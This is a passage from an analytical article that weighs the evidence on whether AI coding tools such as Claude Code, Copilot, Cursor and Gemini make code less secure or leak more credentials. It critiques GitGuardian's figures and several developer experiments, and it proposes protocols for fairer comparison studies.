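"Twice as many" describes 2025 as a whole, but the monthly series shows that the gap had closed by December. GitGuardian links the improvement to Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, either through the model itself or through the way people worked with it. But the decline began after August, so part of it probably came before the release. The tool's labelled commits also rose from 22 in January to more than two million in December, so most of its users at the end of the year were not among its first users. The series ends in December 2025, so it does not cover models released in 2026.

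Commit size accounts for much of the gap in August, when it was widest. From April onward, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as human ones, so the August ratio of 2.4 per commit becomes about 1.2 per line. The report contradicts itself about December, saying both that the sizes had "evened out" by the end of the year and that Claude Code's commits "remain consistently larger". Claude Code's December rate per line was the same as the human one if the sizes were equal, but half of it if Claude Code's commits were still twice as long.

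The rate per line isn't necessarily fairer than the rate per commit, since the tool may have caused the extra lines. But the rate per commit depends on how often developers commit. A developer who splits a day's work into ten commits will have a tenth of the leak rate of one who puts the same work, with the same leaked key, in a single commit.

On its web page for the report, GitGuardian gives the result as "2x" for "AI-assisted commits" in general. But it published rates only for Claude Code, even though it also counted commits from tools such as Cursor and Lovable.

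### Repositories that list Copilot

A year earlier, GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) made a similar claim about GitHub Copilot under the heading "Copilot increases secrets incidence rate by 40%". In a sample of 19,151 public repositories that used Copilot, 6.4% had leaked at least one secret, compared with 4.6% of all public repositories, a ratio of 1.39.

GitGuardian treated a repository as using Copilot if its development container configuration file listed Copilot among the code editor extensions to install. A development container is a ready-made working environment that gives everyone on a project the same tools. The listing doesn't show that Copilot wrote any of the code, let alone the line with the secret.

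The comparison group is an even bigger problem. It consists of all public repositories, including lecture notes, abandoned exercises and personal web pages that never needed a password. A project with a development container is more likely to be a working application that connects to databases and paid services. It may also have more commits, and so more chances to leak a secret. If every commit had a 0.1% chance of leaking a secret, 4.6% of repositories with 47 commits would have leaked at least one, as would 6.4% of repositories with 66 commits. Having 40% more commits would therefore be enough to produce GitGuardian's result.

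GitGuardian made this objection itself about another figure in the same report. Among 2,584 repositories that used a secrets manager, a service for keeping credentials out of code, 5.1% had leaked a secret, which is also above the 4.6% average. GitGuardian called the numbers "not directly comparable" because such projects are more likely to handle sensitive information, while many public repositories may never deal with secrets. The same reasoning applies to the Copilot sample, but GitGuardian explained that sample's higher rate only by suggesting that AI-written code may be less secure and that assistants may push developers to put productivity first.

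Repositories with a development container but no Copilot would have been a much better comparison group. GitGuardian could have found them with the same kind of file.

### Fewer credentials in agents' pull requests

In Kraishan's study of five agents, by contrast, text patterns matched a hard-coded credential in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones. The odds of a match were 61% lower for the agents, with a 95% confidence interval of 38% to 75%.

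Kraishan found a match in 0.5% of pull requests from both Codex and Cursor, but in 3.3% of those from Claude Code. The paper calls this a fourfold spread, but 3.3% is more than six times 0.5%. The Claude Code figure represents about 8 of only 241 pull requests, and its 95% interval, roughly 1.7% to 6.4%, includes the human rate. Claude Code's pull requests were also far longer than people's, so even a real difference might disappear if matches were counted per line.

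The similarity between Kraishan's 3.3% for Claude Code and GitGuardian's 3.2% is a coincidence, so the first doesn't confirm the second. Kraishan's figure is the percentage of pull requests, each of which can contain many commits, that match a pattern at least once. GitGuardian's is the number of secrets per 100 commits after filtering.

The two studies also searched different places. Kraishan analysed only lines of Python, JavaScript and TypeScript in projects with more than 100 stars, so a key in a separate settings file would not count. GitGuardian scans public commits of every kind, including those in personal projects that nobody reviews. Agents could therefore put fewer credentials in the program code of established projects while their users leak more in settings files elsewhere. Kraishan did not check whether the matched credentials worked, so some may be placeholders or test passwords.

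### Why a made-up password is not a leak

The differences look much larger in the Java functions that Improta and colleagues compared. The table gives the number of Semgrep findings among the 221,795 functions from each author.

| | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | 784 | about 1,700 | 5,199 | 901 |
| Hard-coded cryptographic keys (CWE-321) | 541 | 989 | about 1,800 | 367 |

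DeepSeek-Coder's code had 6.6 times as many credential findings as human-written code. Qwen2.5-Coder's code had 15% more credential findings than human-written code but about a third fewer cryptographic key findings, so its total for the two categories was slightly below the human total.

Improta and colleagues present these findings as weaknesses and do not call them leaks. The distinction matters because the models received only a description and the first line of each function, with no credentials. A model that had to connect to a database might write something like this:

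```java
Connection connect() throws SQLException {
    return DriverManager.getConnection(
        "jdbc:mysql://localhost/mydb", "root", "password123");
}
```

The hardcoded password is a weakness, but it isn't yet a leak, because the model made it up and no database uses it. It becomes a leak if a developer publishes the file after replacing `password123` with a real password or setting up a database that uses `password123`. If the developer moves the password out of the code before publishing it, nothing leaks. The paired data therefore show how often models write code with hardcoded passwords, but not how often that code leads to a leak.

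Some of the 784 findings in the human functions may be real passwords, since those functions came from working projects. The human code may therefore have exposed more usable secrets than DeepSeek-Coder's, even though it had far fewer findings.

Models can also reproduce real secrets from their training data. GitGuardian describes an earlier study in which researchers extracted secrets from Copilot and found that at least 200 of them (7.4%) matched real secrets on GitHub. The researchers did not check whether the credentials still worked. Those secrets were already public, so repeating them spreads an old leak but does not expose a new credential.

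In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-ons that give an AI agent instructions and scripts for a particular task. After discarding comments and obvious placeholders such as `your-api-key-here`, they found hard-coded credentials in 107 skills. About 72% of these cases had commit messages that referred to an AI tool. The researchers concluded that hard-coded credentials are disproportionately linked to AI-assisted work.

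That conclusion needs a figure for the other skills, which the paper does not give. If 60% of all the skills had such commit messages, the AI-assisted ones would contain hard-coded credentials 1.7 times as often as the rest, but if 85% did, they would do so less than half as often. A high share is plausible, because people who write add-ons for AI agents probably use AI tools often.

### Other explanations for GitGuardian's gap

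GitGuardian's data show that commits with Claude Code's trailer contained more secrets on average for part of 2025. The AI tool is one of several possible causes.

Claude Code's users may have been less experienced. GitGuardian reports that 54% of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 had made their first commit that year, and these newcomers may leak more secrets and use Claude Code more.

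The projects may also have needed more keys. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. People who build applications with language models need keys for those services, and they may be more likely to use an AI tool to write the code. Many also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and some popular setup guides include a step that puts the key directly in a configuration file. Leaks in these files peaked in August, as Claude Code's leak rate did. But GitGuardian found only 24,008 different secrets in them over the year, while Claude Code's 0.9% of all leaks is about 258,000. MCP files can therefore explain only a small part of Claude Code's total, unless copies of the same secrets inflate that total.

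GitHub's push protection could also widen the gap. It blocks commits that contain recognised secrets before they become public, and GitHub switched it on by default for public repositories. GitGuardian says keys from newer AI companies are much more likely to get through, citing the 113,000 DeepSeek keys it found in 2025.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose AI-assisted and human commits both contain 30 secrets per 1,000 commits before any blocking, and push protection stops 80% of the secrets in formats it supports. If it supports the formats of 80% of the secrets in the human commits, 10.8 secrets per 1,000 commits become public. If it supports the formats of only 40% of those in the AI-assisted commits, 20.4 become public. The public leak rate is then 1.9 times as high for the AI-assisted commits, although both groups contained secrets at the same rate before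 blocking.

The tool can also leak secrets without writing them into the program. When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, the user can tell it not to ask again. According to Cornelißen's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026), the tool then saves the whole command, including any password, in a settings file inside the project folder. A developer who later commits that folder also commits the password. Apiiro found 2,539 real secrets in 1,994 public repositories as a result. It reproduced the behaviour with recent models, so the cause is how Claude Code stores permissions, not the model's code. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) adds that some of the secrets Apiiro found were in saved transcripts of conversations with agents.

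Unless Apiiro missed most of the cases, this route is too rare to explain GitGuardian's gap, since 2,539 is about 1% of 258,000. Such leaks may still be undercounted. According to BD TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), a scan of about 46,500 published software packages found 428 that included the settings file, and 33 of those files contained working credentials. Ordinary scanners often miss these credentials because they are inside stored commands. GitGuardian also attributes such a leak to Claude Code only if the commit has Claude Code's trailer, so if the developer commits the folder by hand, the leak will count as human.

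GitGuardian writes that the gap "should not be read as a simple tool failure", because developers decide what to accept, edit and publish. They can ignore a warning or even ask the model to include a key. In its full report, the company goes further and says that leaked secrets "ultimately reflect human decisions". Developers are responsible for what they commit, but the tool may still affect whether secrets leak. For example, a developer who tells Claude Code to stop asking about a database command has chosen to avoid interruptions, but may not know that the password is now in a file.

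## How much of the difference comes from the developer?

GitGuardian's data cannot separate the effect of Claude Code in 2025 from the effect of who was using it, and every comparison of labelled and unlabelled changes has the same problem. The most obvious confounder is the developer's experience, which can make AI-assisted code look worse even if the tools have no effect.

In this invented example, beginners use AI more than experienced developers do. Of the beginners' changes, 12% contain a flaw, compared with 4% of the experienced developers' changes, whether or not they use AI:

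| Who made the change | With AI: flawed / all | Without AI: flawed / all |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 48 / 400 | 12 / 100 |
| Experienced developers | 4 / 100 | 16 / 400 |
| All | 52 / 500 (10.4%) | 28 / 500 (5.6%) |

The AI-assisted changes have almost twice the flaw rate of the unassisted ones, although the tool has no effect on the flaw rate. If experienced developers were the heavier users instead, the two rates would swap and the tool would appear to nearly halve the flaw rate.

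Researchers could compare beginners with beginners if they knew each developer's experience, but project records rarely include this. Experience is also hard to separate from AI habits. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an interview study of 15 professional developers, distinguishes those who began their careers before AI tools were widely available from those who trained and started work with them. The second group necessarily has fewer years of experience.

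An experiment avoids this problem by assigning the tool at random. A developer who is experienced, careful or tired is then equally likely to end up in either group.

### Two early experiments

The abstract Schneier quoted is from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 54 people, mostly students at two American universities, and randomly gave about two-thirds of them an assistant based on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002. After exclusions, 33 people had the assistant and 14 did not. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours for six short tasks, one of which the researchers later discarded as too vague. Two raters judged each answer by hand.

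The table shows what share of each group gave a fully secure answer and what share gave a clearly insecure one. The remaining answers were partly secure or impossible to judge.

| Task | Secure: with AI | Secure: without | Insecure: with AI | Insecure: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Restrict access to one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
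| Add a database entry (JavaScript, SQL) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Format a number (C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

The group with AI did worse on four of the five tasks, but the control group was so small that one person's answer changes its result by 7 percentage points. For message signing, 1 of the 33 people with AI gave a secure answer, compared with 3 of the 14 in the control group. Perry and colleagues report a p-value of 0.039 for this difference, but the test they used is unreliable for such small counts. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small counts, gives about 0.07.

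The SQL result has a different problem. In the paper's text, 7% of the control group (1 person) wrote code open to SQL injection, but in its results table the figure is 21% (3 people). The reported p-value of 0.041 matches the lower figure. With 3 people, it would be about 0.32, far from significant.

Perry and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for security classes, student status and years of programming. None of the five differences between the groups remained significant after a correction for testing several tasks. Across all tasks, the odds of a secure answer were 47% lower with the assistant (95% confidence interval from 72% lower to 2% higher, p = 0.056). This is evidence that the assistant made answers less secure, but it is weaker evidence than the abstract's phrase "significantly less secure code" implies.

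On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure on average. Within that group, people with secure answers on the folder task rated their trust in the AI at 1.5 on average, while those with insecure answers rated it at 4.0.

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They randomly divided 105 students into two groups and gave them two weeks to write 11 C functions for a shopping list program. One group received autocomplete suggestions from code-cushman-001, a smaller OpenAI model. Only 58 students submitted code, 29 in each group, according to the paper's table of participants. Three of the researchers read the code together without knowing which group it came from.

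They used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects are not much worse than those of the alternative. The test starts from the assumption that the AI group's rate of severe flaws is more than 10% higher, then measures how strong the evidence against that assumption is. At the usual 5% threshold, they could reject the assumption for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

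Those tests measured flaws per line, and the result depends on that choice. Sandoval and colleagues counted 451 severe flaws in the AI group's 204 functions that compiled, about 2.2 per function, and 290 in the control group's 139, about 2.1 per function.

| Severe flaws | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Per line | up to 22% lower | – |
| Per function | 2.21 | 2.09 |
| Per student | 15.6 | 10.0 |

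The AI group had fewer severe flaws per line, 6% more per function, and 56% more per student. The per-student figure is so high because the students with AI completed many more functions. The study gives some evidence that the assistant did not make a given amount of C code much less secure, but it doesn't support the abstract's broader claim that using language models "does not introduce new security risks".

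### Why the two results differ

The two experiments' results agree more than their conclusions do. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their one C task, where the assistant often answered in JavaScript or Go and nobody copied its output directly. Their largest differences came from tasks that depended on choosing a safe cipher or library, or on knowing about an unusual kind of file link. On such tasks, a single confident suggestion of a poor library can make the solution insecure.

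In the shopping list program, the flaws came mostly from careless memory handling, and students made these mistakes with or without AI. The average function had more than two severe flaws in both groups. Students with AI typed about 60% of their lines themselves, and those lines contained 63% of their flaws, so the suggestions they accepted were about as flawed as their own code.

The statistical questions differed too. Perry and colleagues looked for evidence that the AI group did worse, while Sandoval and colleagues looked for evidence that it did no more than 10% worse. Both samples were small, and both sets of results are compatible with modest harm from the assistant.

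*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a third early experiment, in which Asare, Nagappan and Asokan had 25 students and professionals complete two C tasks with and without Copilot. Copilot users wrote more secure code for the harder task, but Copilot had no effect on security in the easier one.

### Freelancers with Gemini

Jost and colleagues ran their own, larger experiment with 159 developers hired through the freelance site Upwork. Each developer completed a small Python web application in which users register, log in and manage a list of links. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. All the developers knew they should pay attention to security.

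Two researchers checked each working application for five flaws and gave one point for each that was absent.

| Applications with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Forged requests accepted | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor input checks | 83% | 90% | 78% |
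| Average score out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini made no significant difference. But participants with Gemini scored better, and the comparison between paid Gemini and no AI came close to significance (p = 0.065 after correction for multiple comparisons, 0.025 before). They had planned for 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect, but only 138 submitted working code. The study could easily have missed a smaller benefit, as they acknowledge.

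Their other main conclusion is that programming experience improves security and that Gemini cannot fully replace it. Experience did predict the score, but only weakly (a correlation of 0.2). The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives two figures. In the text, an extra standard deviation of experience, about five years, multiplies the odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.43, but in the table of model results and another sentence, it multiplies them by 1.23.

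Paid Gemini multiplied those odds by 1.54 compared with no AI. Taken at face value, that is a larger increase than the one associated with five extra years of experience on either figure, so the estimates hardly show that Gemini is a poor substitute for experience. A proper test of substitution would check whether Gemini helped inexperienced developers more than experienced ones, but Jost and colleagues' model has no term for that. The researchers also could not assign experience at random, so the more experienced developers may have differed in other ways.

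Security experience had no clear benefit. Developers who reported some averaged 1.95 points, and those who reported none averaged 2.20. The gap came almost entirely from the paid Gemini group, where the 19 developers without security experience averaged 2.68 and the 31 with it averaged 2.00. Without AI, developers with and without security experience scored almost the same. These subgroups are small, but they give reason not to assume that a confounder always works in the expected direction. Such studies can also count anything from a single course to a career as "experience".

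It is also unclear whether participants were randomly assigned to tools. Jost and colleagues write that they assigned people to groups but describe no random procedure. They excluded 30 of 189 people for not following the instructions, yet each group ended up with exactly 53, which suggests that they kept recruiting until each group was full.

### Copilot and Java security functions

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested professional developers on ready-made security functions, which are easy to set up wrongly. They advertised on the site Freelancer for people with at least a year of Java experience and received 207 applications. They invited 143 applicants and 75 registered, but 11 withdrew and 15 missed their session. The researchers excluded another 5 for breaking the rules, for example by apparently using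 AI when it was not allowed, which left 44 participants.

Each developer did one task with Copilot, which ran on GPT-4o, and a different task without it, so there was no separate control group. Random assignment determined which task came first and which one had Copilot. For each task, 22 developers had Copilot and 22 did not. This design balances experience well because every developer worked both with and without Copilot.

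One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a desktop application count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. Participants knew that the researchers would assess security as well as function. Two reviewers independently checked each submission by hand against a list of known mistakes, because the automatic tool they tried had missed the relevant ones. Their agreement was very high (Cohen's kappa of 0.97).

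Copilot helped developers finish faster and more often. Everyone completed the connection task, taking 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without.

The security results hardly differed, because nobody wrote a fully secure solution to either task. On the encrypted connection task, 18 developers with Copilot and 19 without allowed outdated versions of the encryption protocol. One with Copilot and two without accepted any server's certificate, which would let an attacker impersonate the server. None of the 44 checked that the certificate belonged to the server being contacted. On the Gmail task, several mistakes appeared in every solution the reviewers assessed, with or without Copilot.

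Mousavi and colleagues conclude that Copilot didn't add security risk in their setting. Their data can't support much more than that, because a test that everyone fails can't show who is better. Even for the outdated protocols, where some people succeeded, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 26 percentage points in Copilot's favour to 17 points against it. An easier task, or one with partial credit for each defence, would have made any difference easier to detect.

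Developers were often overconfident, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, only one developer with Copilot and three without it said that their solution was insecure. On the Gmail task, two with Copilot and five without it said so. In Jost and colleagues' experiment, too, developers rated the security of their applications an average of 5.2 out of 7 without AI and about 5.4 to 5.5 with it, although the typical application had about three of the five flaws. These later experiments show only small differences in confidence, though Perry and colleagues may be right that AI makes people more confident.

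### Being offered a tool and using it

Mousavi and colleagues recorded participants' screens but acknowledge that "we could not guarantee full compliance" with the ban on AI. The participants worked remotely, so someone could have consulted a chatbot on a phone. Jost and colleagues relied only on participants' own reports. In their survey, 7 people in the group without AI reported using it, and 23 in the Gemini groups reported using a different tool or none.

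Secret AI use makes the groups more alike. Suppose using a tool changes the flaw rate by 12 percentage points, in either direction. If 75% of the people who are offered it use it, and 25% of the control group use it anyway, the observed difference is only half as large:

(0.75 − 0.25) × 12 = 6 percentage points

The 6 points are the effect of offering the tool, and the 12 are the effect of using it. An employer deciding whether to buy licences needs the 6-point figure, because some staff will ignore the tool. A developer deciding whether to use it for the next task needs the 12-point figure. Dividing 6 by 0.5 gives the effect of using the tool only for people whose use depended on the offer, and only if the offer affects security solely through use of the tool.

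The experiments do not all measure the same effect. Perry and colleagues compared people with and without access to an assistant, and those with access could decide whether to use it for each task. Jost and colleagues excluded people who had not used their assigned tool, so their result is closer to the effect of use.

However, removing people can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose the tool has no effect and each group has 50 weaker programmers, 30% of whom write flawed code, and 50 stronger ones, 10% of whom do. Both groups then have a flaw rate of 20%. Now suppose 20 of the weaker programmers in the control group get stuck and turn to AI, and the researchers exclude them. The control group's flaw rate falls to 17.5% (14 of 80 solutions), so the AI group looks worse because the control group has lost some of its weaker programmers.

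Scoring only working code has a similar effect. On the Gmail task, twice as many developers produced working code with Copilot as without it, so those who succeeded without it were probably more skilled on average. Dropouts can also have this effect. In the shopping list experiment, 47 of the 105 students never submitted code, and a struggling student may be more likely to give up without an assistant.

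The safest approach is to analyze all participants in their randomly assigned groups, whatever they did, and to report this result alongside any others. Researchers need to decide in advance how to score participants who submit nothing.

### What random assignment leaves open

Random assignment balances groups only on average, so small groups can still differ by chance. Among the students who finished the shopping list program, the group with the assistant included seven second-year undergraduates and the group without it included two. Larger samples reduce such imbalances, but they don't make the experiment more like ordinary work.

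In all four experiments described in detail here, participants worked on small, artificial programs, and nobody reviewed the code before the researchers scored it. Review might catch the AI's mistakes at a higher or lower rate than people's. In the three experiments since Sandoval and colleagues' study, participants also knew that the tasks involved security. Few managers mention security when they ask for a new feature, and this reminder might hide a difference that would appear when developers weren't thinking about it.

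Many participants also worked with a tool they didn't normally use. Only 8 of the 159 developers in Jost and colleagues' study commonly used paid Gemini, so at least 45 of the 53 in the paid Gemini group did not. After a month of using it, they might have become better at it or stopped checking its answers.

Working without AI is now unusual as well. Only one of the 159 participants said they commonly used no AI tool. The control group therefore consisted largely of people who had temporarily given up their usual tools. They may write less secure code than developers who have always worked without AI. Of the 47 people in the control group whose code worked, 34 said they would have liked AI help.

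Some developers will not take part in a study if they can't use AI. In Jost and colleagues' pilot study, one developer quit after learning that they were in the group without AI. The researchers then stopped telling participants in advance that the study was about AI. If a study announces this, the developers who depend most on AI may stay away, and the study will have little evidence about them.

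Participants usually differ from typical developers in other ways too. Students may lack professional habits, and freelancers on a fixed fee have little reason to spend extra hours on security. Egli and Balebako describe recruitment as a major bottleneck for this kind of research, which helps explain why studies use small convenience samples.

Most importantly, none of these experiments gave developers a coding agent that could build a whole feature by itself. Andročec tested agents on 400 applications, varying the prompt and the tool, but no developers took part. The closest experiment with people is by Becker and colleagues, who randomly allowed or forbade experienced open-source developers to use early-2025 AI tools, including the agentic editor Cursor. According to Egli and Balebako's summary, tasks took 19% longer with AI, but this result is about speed, not security.

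### Following projects before and after adoption

Researchers can also study real projects by following each one before and after it adopts an AI tool. This controls for differences between projects that don't change over time, such as a team that was always inexperienced. But projects also grow, gain users and accumulate warnings for other reasons, and in a simple before-and-after comparison all of these changes would look like effects of the tool.

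A difference-in-differences study compares the change in projects that adopted the tool with the change in similar projects that did not. Suppose the number of warnings rises from 200 to 312 in the adopting projects and from 200 to 240 in the others. Warnings have grown by a factor of 1.56 in the first group and 1.20 in the second, so the estimated effect of adoption is 1.56 / 1.20 = 1.30, a 30% increase in warnings.

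He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, used this method for Cursor and found an increase of that size. They identified 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025, and treated the date each project added the file as its date of adoption. For each one, they looked for three projects without such a file that had the same main language and were similar in age, activity and growth over the previous months. Some of these matched more than one Cursor project, so the comparison group contained 1,380 projects.

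They then ran the static analyser SonarQube on each project month by month. After adoption, the number of warnings was 30% higher than the model predicted it would have been without Cursor (95% confidence interval: roughly 18% to 44%), and a measure of how hard the code is to understand was 42% higher. Lines added each month rose three- to fivefold at first, but the increase disappeared after two months.

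The result depends on the parallel trends assumption that, on average, the adopting projects would have changed in the same way as the others if they had not adopted Cursor. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the groups were already diverging before adoption. He and colleagues found no significant sign that they were.

That check cannot detect other changes that coincide with adoption. If a project takes on a beginner who brings Cursor along, the estimated effect of Cursor includes the effect of the new developer. This is plausible because half the adopting projects had three contributors or fewer. A team might also adopt Cursor because it is about to start a large rewrite. He et al. list developer expertise and project complexity among the factors their matching may have missed.

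Their estimate is also closer to the effect of offering a tool than of using it, because a configuration file doesn't show how much the team used Cursor. Developers in the comparison projects may have used Copilot or ChatGPT, so the 30% figure compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, which already included some AI.

The estimate also adjusts for the number of lines in each project so that ordinary growth doesn't look like a decline in quality. But Cursor may have added some of those lines, and the 30% excludes any extra warnings that came simply from having more code.

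For security, the main limitation is that the total also counts warnings about reliability and maintainability. In Liu and colleagues' study of AI-labelled commits, which used different analysers, fewer than 5% of the findings concerned security. If the share is similar here, a project's total could rise from 100 to 130 while its security warnings stayed at 5 or doubled to 10. Repeating the analysis with only the security warnings would show how much they changed.

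## What would a credible comparison study require?

The results so far agree less than people suggest when they defend the evidence by saying that many imperfect studies point the same way. Egli and Balebako found that earlier comparisons of people and models contradicted each other, and the experiments with developers range from apparent harm to apparent benefit. Even where results do agree, the flaws of individual studies can still matter, because agreement between flawed studies is sometimes strong evidence and sometimes worth very little.

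### When agreement between studies helps

Agreement among studies helps when their errors are independent. Suppose nine studies each misjudge the difference in flaw rates by about 3 percentage points, some too high and some too low. Their average will typically be off by 3 / √9 = 1 point. If all nine also use an analyser that adds 2 points to the rate for AI-written code, averaging won't reduce that error. With 100 such studies, the random error shrinks to 0.3 points but the average is still 2 points too high, so the extra studies mostly make people more confident in a wrong estimate.

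Studies of AI-written code share many sources of error. Most rely on a few static analysers, chiefly CodeQL and Semgrep. Several, including those by Siddiq and colleagues and by Kraishan, also use AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) also used it for *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* and found misclassified and missing pull requests when they checked it. Any study that used the original labels inherited those mistakes.

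Benchmarks also share a way of choosing tasks. Ten benchmarks that all base their tasks on MITRE's list of dangerous weaknesses may well give the same result, that models often fail on such tasks, but this consistency is no evidence about ordinary code.

Selective publication alone can make published studies agree. *SoK: I Have the (Developer) Power!* (Ortloff, Tiefenau and Smith, 2023) notes that non-significant results are less likely to be published. It reviewed 54 papers on how developers and other experts deal with security. Only 9.3% contained any power analysis, a calculation of the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size. In the 20 studies that reported enough detail to calculate this chance, it averaged 74% for a large effect, 46% for a medium one and 13% for a small one.

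Suppose 7.5% of changes made with AI and 5% of those made without it contain a flaw, and many teams each compare 250 changes per group. Only about one team in five will find a statistically significant difference, because at this sample size the observed gap must be roughly 4 percentage points or more, and the true gap is 2.5. If only those teams publish, nearly all the published studies will agree that changes made with AI are flawed more often, but they will overstate the gap by more than half.

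Agreement between studies of the same target quantity is most convincing when the studies have different weaknesses. Andročec makes a similar argument about statistics. He fitted two models with different assumptions to his 400 applications, and they agreed almost exactly on the effect of the security paragraph. This is a good answer to doubts about the statistics, but not to doubts about the scanners, because both models used the same scanner findings.

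### A protocol for model against person

To estimate the same-task difference, researchers need tasks that nobody chose for their flaws. They could proceed like this:

1. Draw tasks at random from work that a range of projects really needed, such as resolved issues, before anyone checks the resulting code for flaws.
2. Restore each project to its state before the change. Give the person and the model the same description, files and tests, and use tasks newer than the model's training data.
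3. Have at least two developers do each task, and spread the tasks over many developers with a known range of experience.
4. Run a current model several times on each task, in a tool that people use, with its usual settings and the ability to read the project and run the tests.
5. Collect the first version that each submits as finished, before any review. Test whether it works, then assess its security.

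If flaws are rare, the researchers can include extra tasks from areas such as login and payments, then weight each group's results by its share of real tasks. Suppose 10% of real tasks are in these areas, and the model's code is flawed in 20% of them and 1% of the others. The overall flaw rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%, whatever mix of tasks the researchers tested.

The surrounding project matters because coding agents read it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) examines whether agents copy existing flaws into new code, partly by having them write code at the sites of known memory-safety flaws in real C and C++ projects. That is a sensible way to study copying, but a comparison with people needs the ordinary mix of sound and flawed code around each task, since people copy from existing code too.

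Deciding what counts as fair treatment is harder. Egli and Balebako propose "species-fair" comparisons, in which people and models receive identical instructions and researchers run all the code in identical environments. They tested their system by giving 13 Python exercises to five OpenAI models 60 times each. Of the 3,900 planned answers, 3,832 ran and 2,615 were correct. Answers often failed because the program expected a file that didn't exist, such as `password.txt`, or because the model's reply wasn't a program. The models never saw the results of running their code, whereas a programmer would normally run the program, notice the problem and fix it.

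Identical instructions can therefore leave people and models in unequal conditions. Treating both sides identically suits a study of underlying ability, but letting each work in its usual way is more useful to someone deciding whether to hand over a task. Egli and Balebako acknowledge that the human solutions in that trial run also had an advantage, because many came from high-ranking entrants on a public leaderboard and all the solutions worked.

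Repeated answers show how much a model varies, but they can't replace additional tasks. In the same trial run, the exercise predicted whether an answer was correct much better than the choice of model did. If answers to the same task have a correlation of 0.5, then 60 of them carry about as much information about tasks in general as two independent answers:

60 / (1 + 59 × 0.5) ≈ 2.0

Five answers to the same task already provide as much information as 1.7 independent answers. A team that can collect 6,000 answers should therefore get five for each of 1,200 tasks instead of 60 for each of 100.

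### A protocol for the effect of a tool

To compare the security of code that developers write with and without an AI tool, researchers need to randomize by developer or by task. If they randomize by developer, each person either uses the tool for the whole study or never uses it. If they randomize by task, each person does some tasks with the tool and some without.

METR (2026), the group that found the 19% slowdown in early 2025, tried assignment by task in a follow-up experiment on real projects. 57 open-source developers described tasks they planned to do, and METR then randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish the tasks where AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them. Assigning developers instead of tasks would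 reduce the first problem, but METR expects that more people would then refuse to take part.

To stop experience from differing between groups by chance, researchers can sort participants into experience bands and randomise within each band in small blocks. Mousavi and colleagues used blocks of four, though without experience bands, which kept their four combinations of task order and Copilot use equal in size. Testing whether the tool helps beginners more than veterans is a separate aim that requires more data. With equal numbers of beginners and veterans, detecting a difference between the tool's effects on the two groups takes about four times as many tasks as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

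The code editor should log which tool and version each developer used, what they asked for and which suggestions they kept. Researchers can use these logs to identify developers who broke the rules, but the main analysis should still compare the groups as assigned.

Each change should then go through the project's normal review, preferably by someone who doesn't know which group it came from. Scoring the code before and after review would show whether reviewers catch the tool's mistakes as often as people's. The study should also last long enough for developers to settle into ordinary habits with the tool.

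Participants shouldn't be reminded about security, because reminders can have a large effect. The database that Ortloff and colleagues compiled includes an experiment with 40 computer science students who had to build password storage. 70% of those told to store the passwords securely attempted it, compared with 10% of the others. Researchers can instead describe the tasks as a manager would and explain the security assessment afterwards, with approval from an ethics board.

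### A protocol for code in real projects

For the labelled-code difference, the most valuable improvement would be to record authorship as the code is written. As Segal and colleagues point out, an agent's name on a commit is evidence that it took part, but it doesn't identify the lines the agent wrote. A code editor can detect whether a line was typed, accepted from a suggestion or written by an agent, and could save that with the commit. Text pasted from a browser would need its own category, because the editor can't detect whether it came from a chatbot. Developers would have good reason to worry about employers reading these records, so storing only totals for each change may be better.

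With those records, researchers could match each AI-written change with a human-written one for the same kind of task in the same project and period. They should classify each task from the description written before the work began, because the finished code reflects who wrote it.

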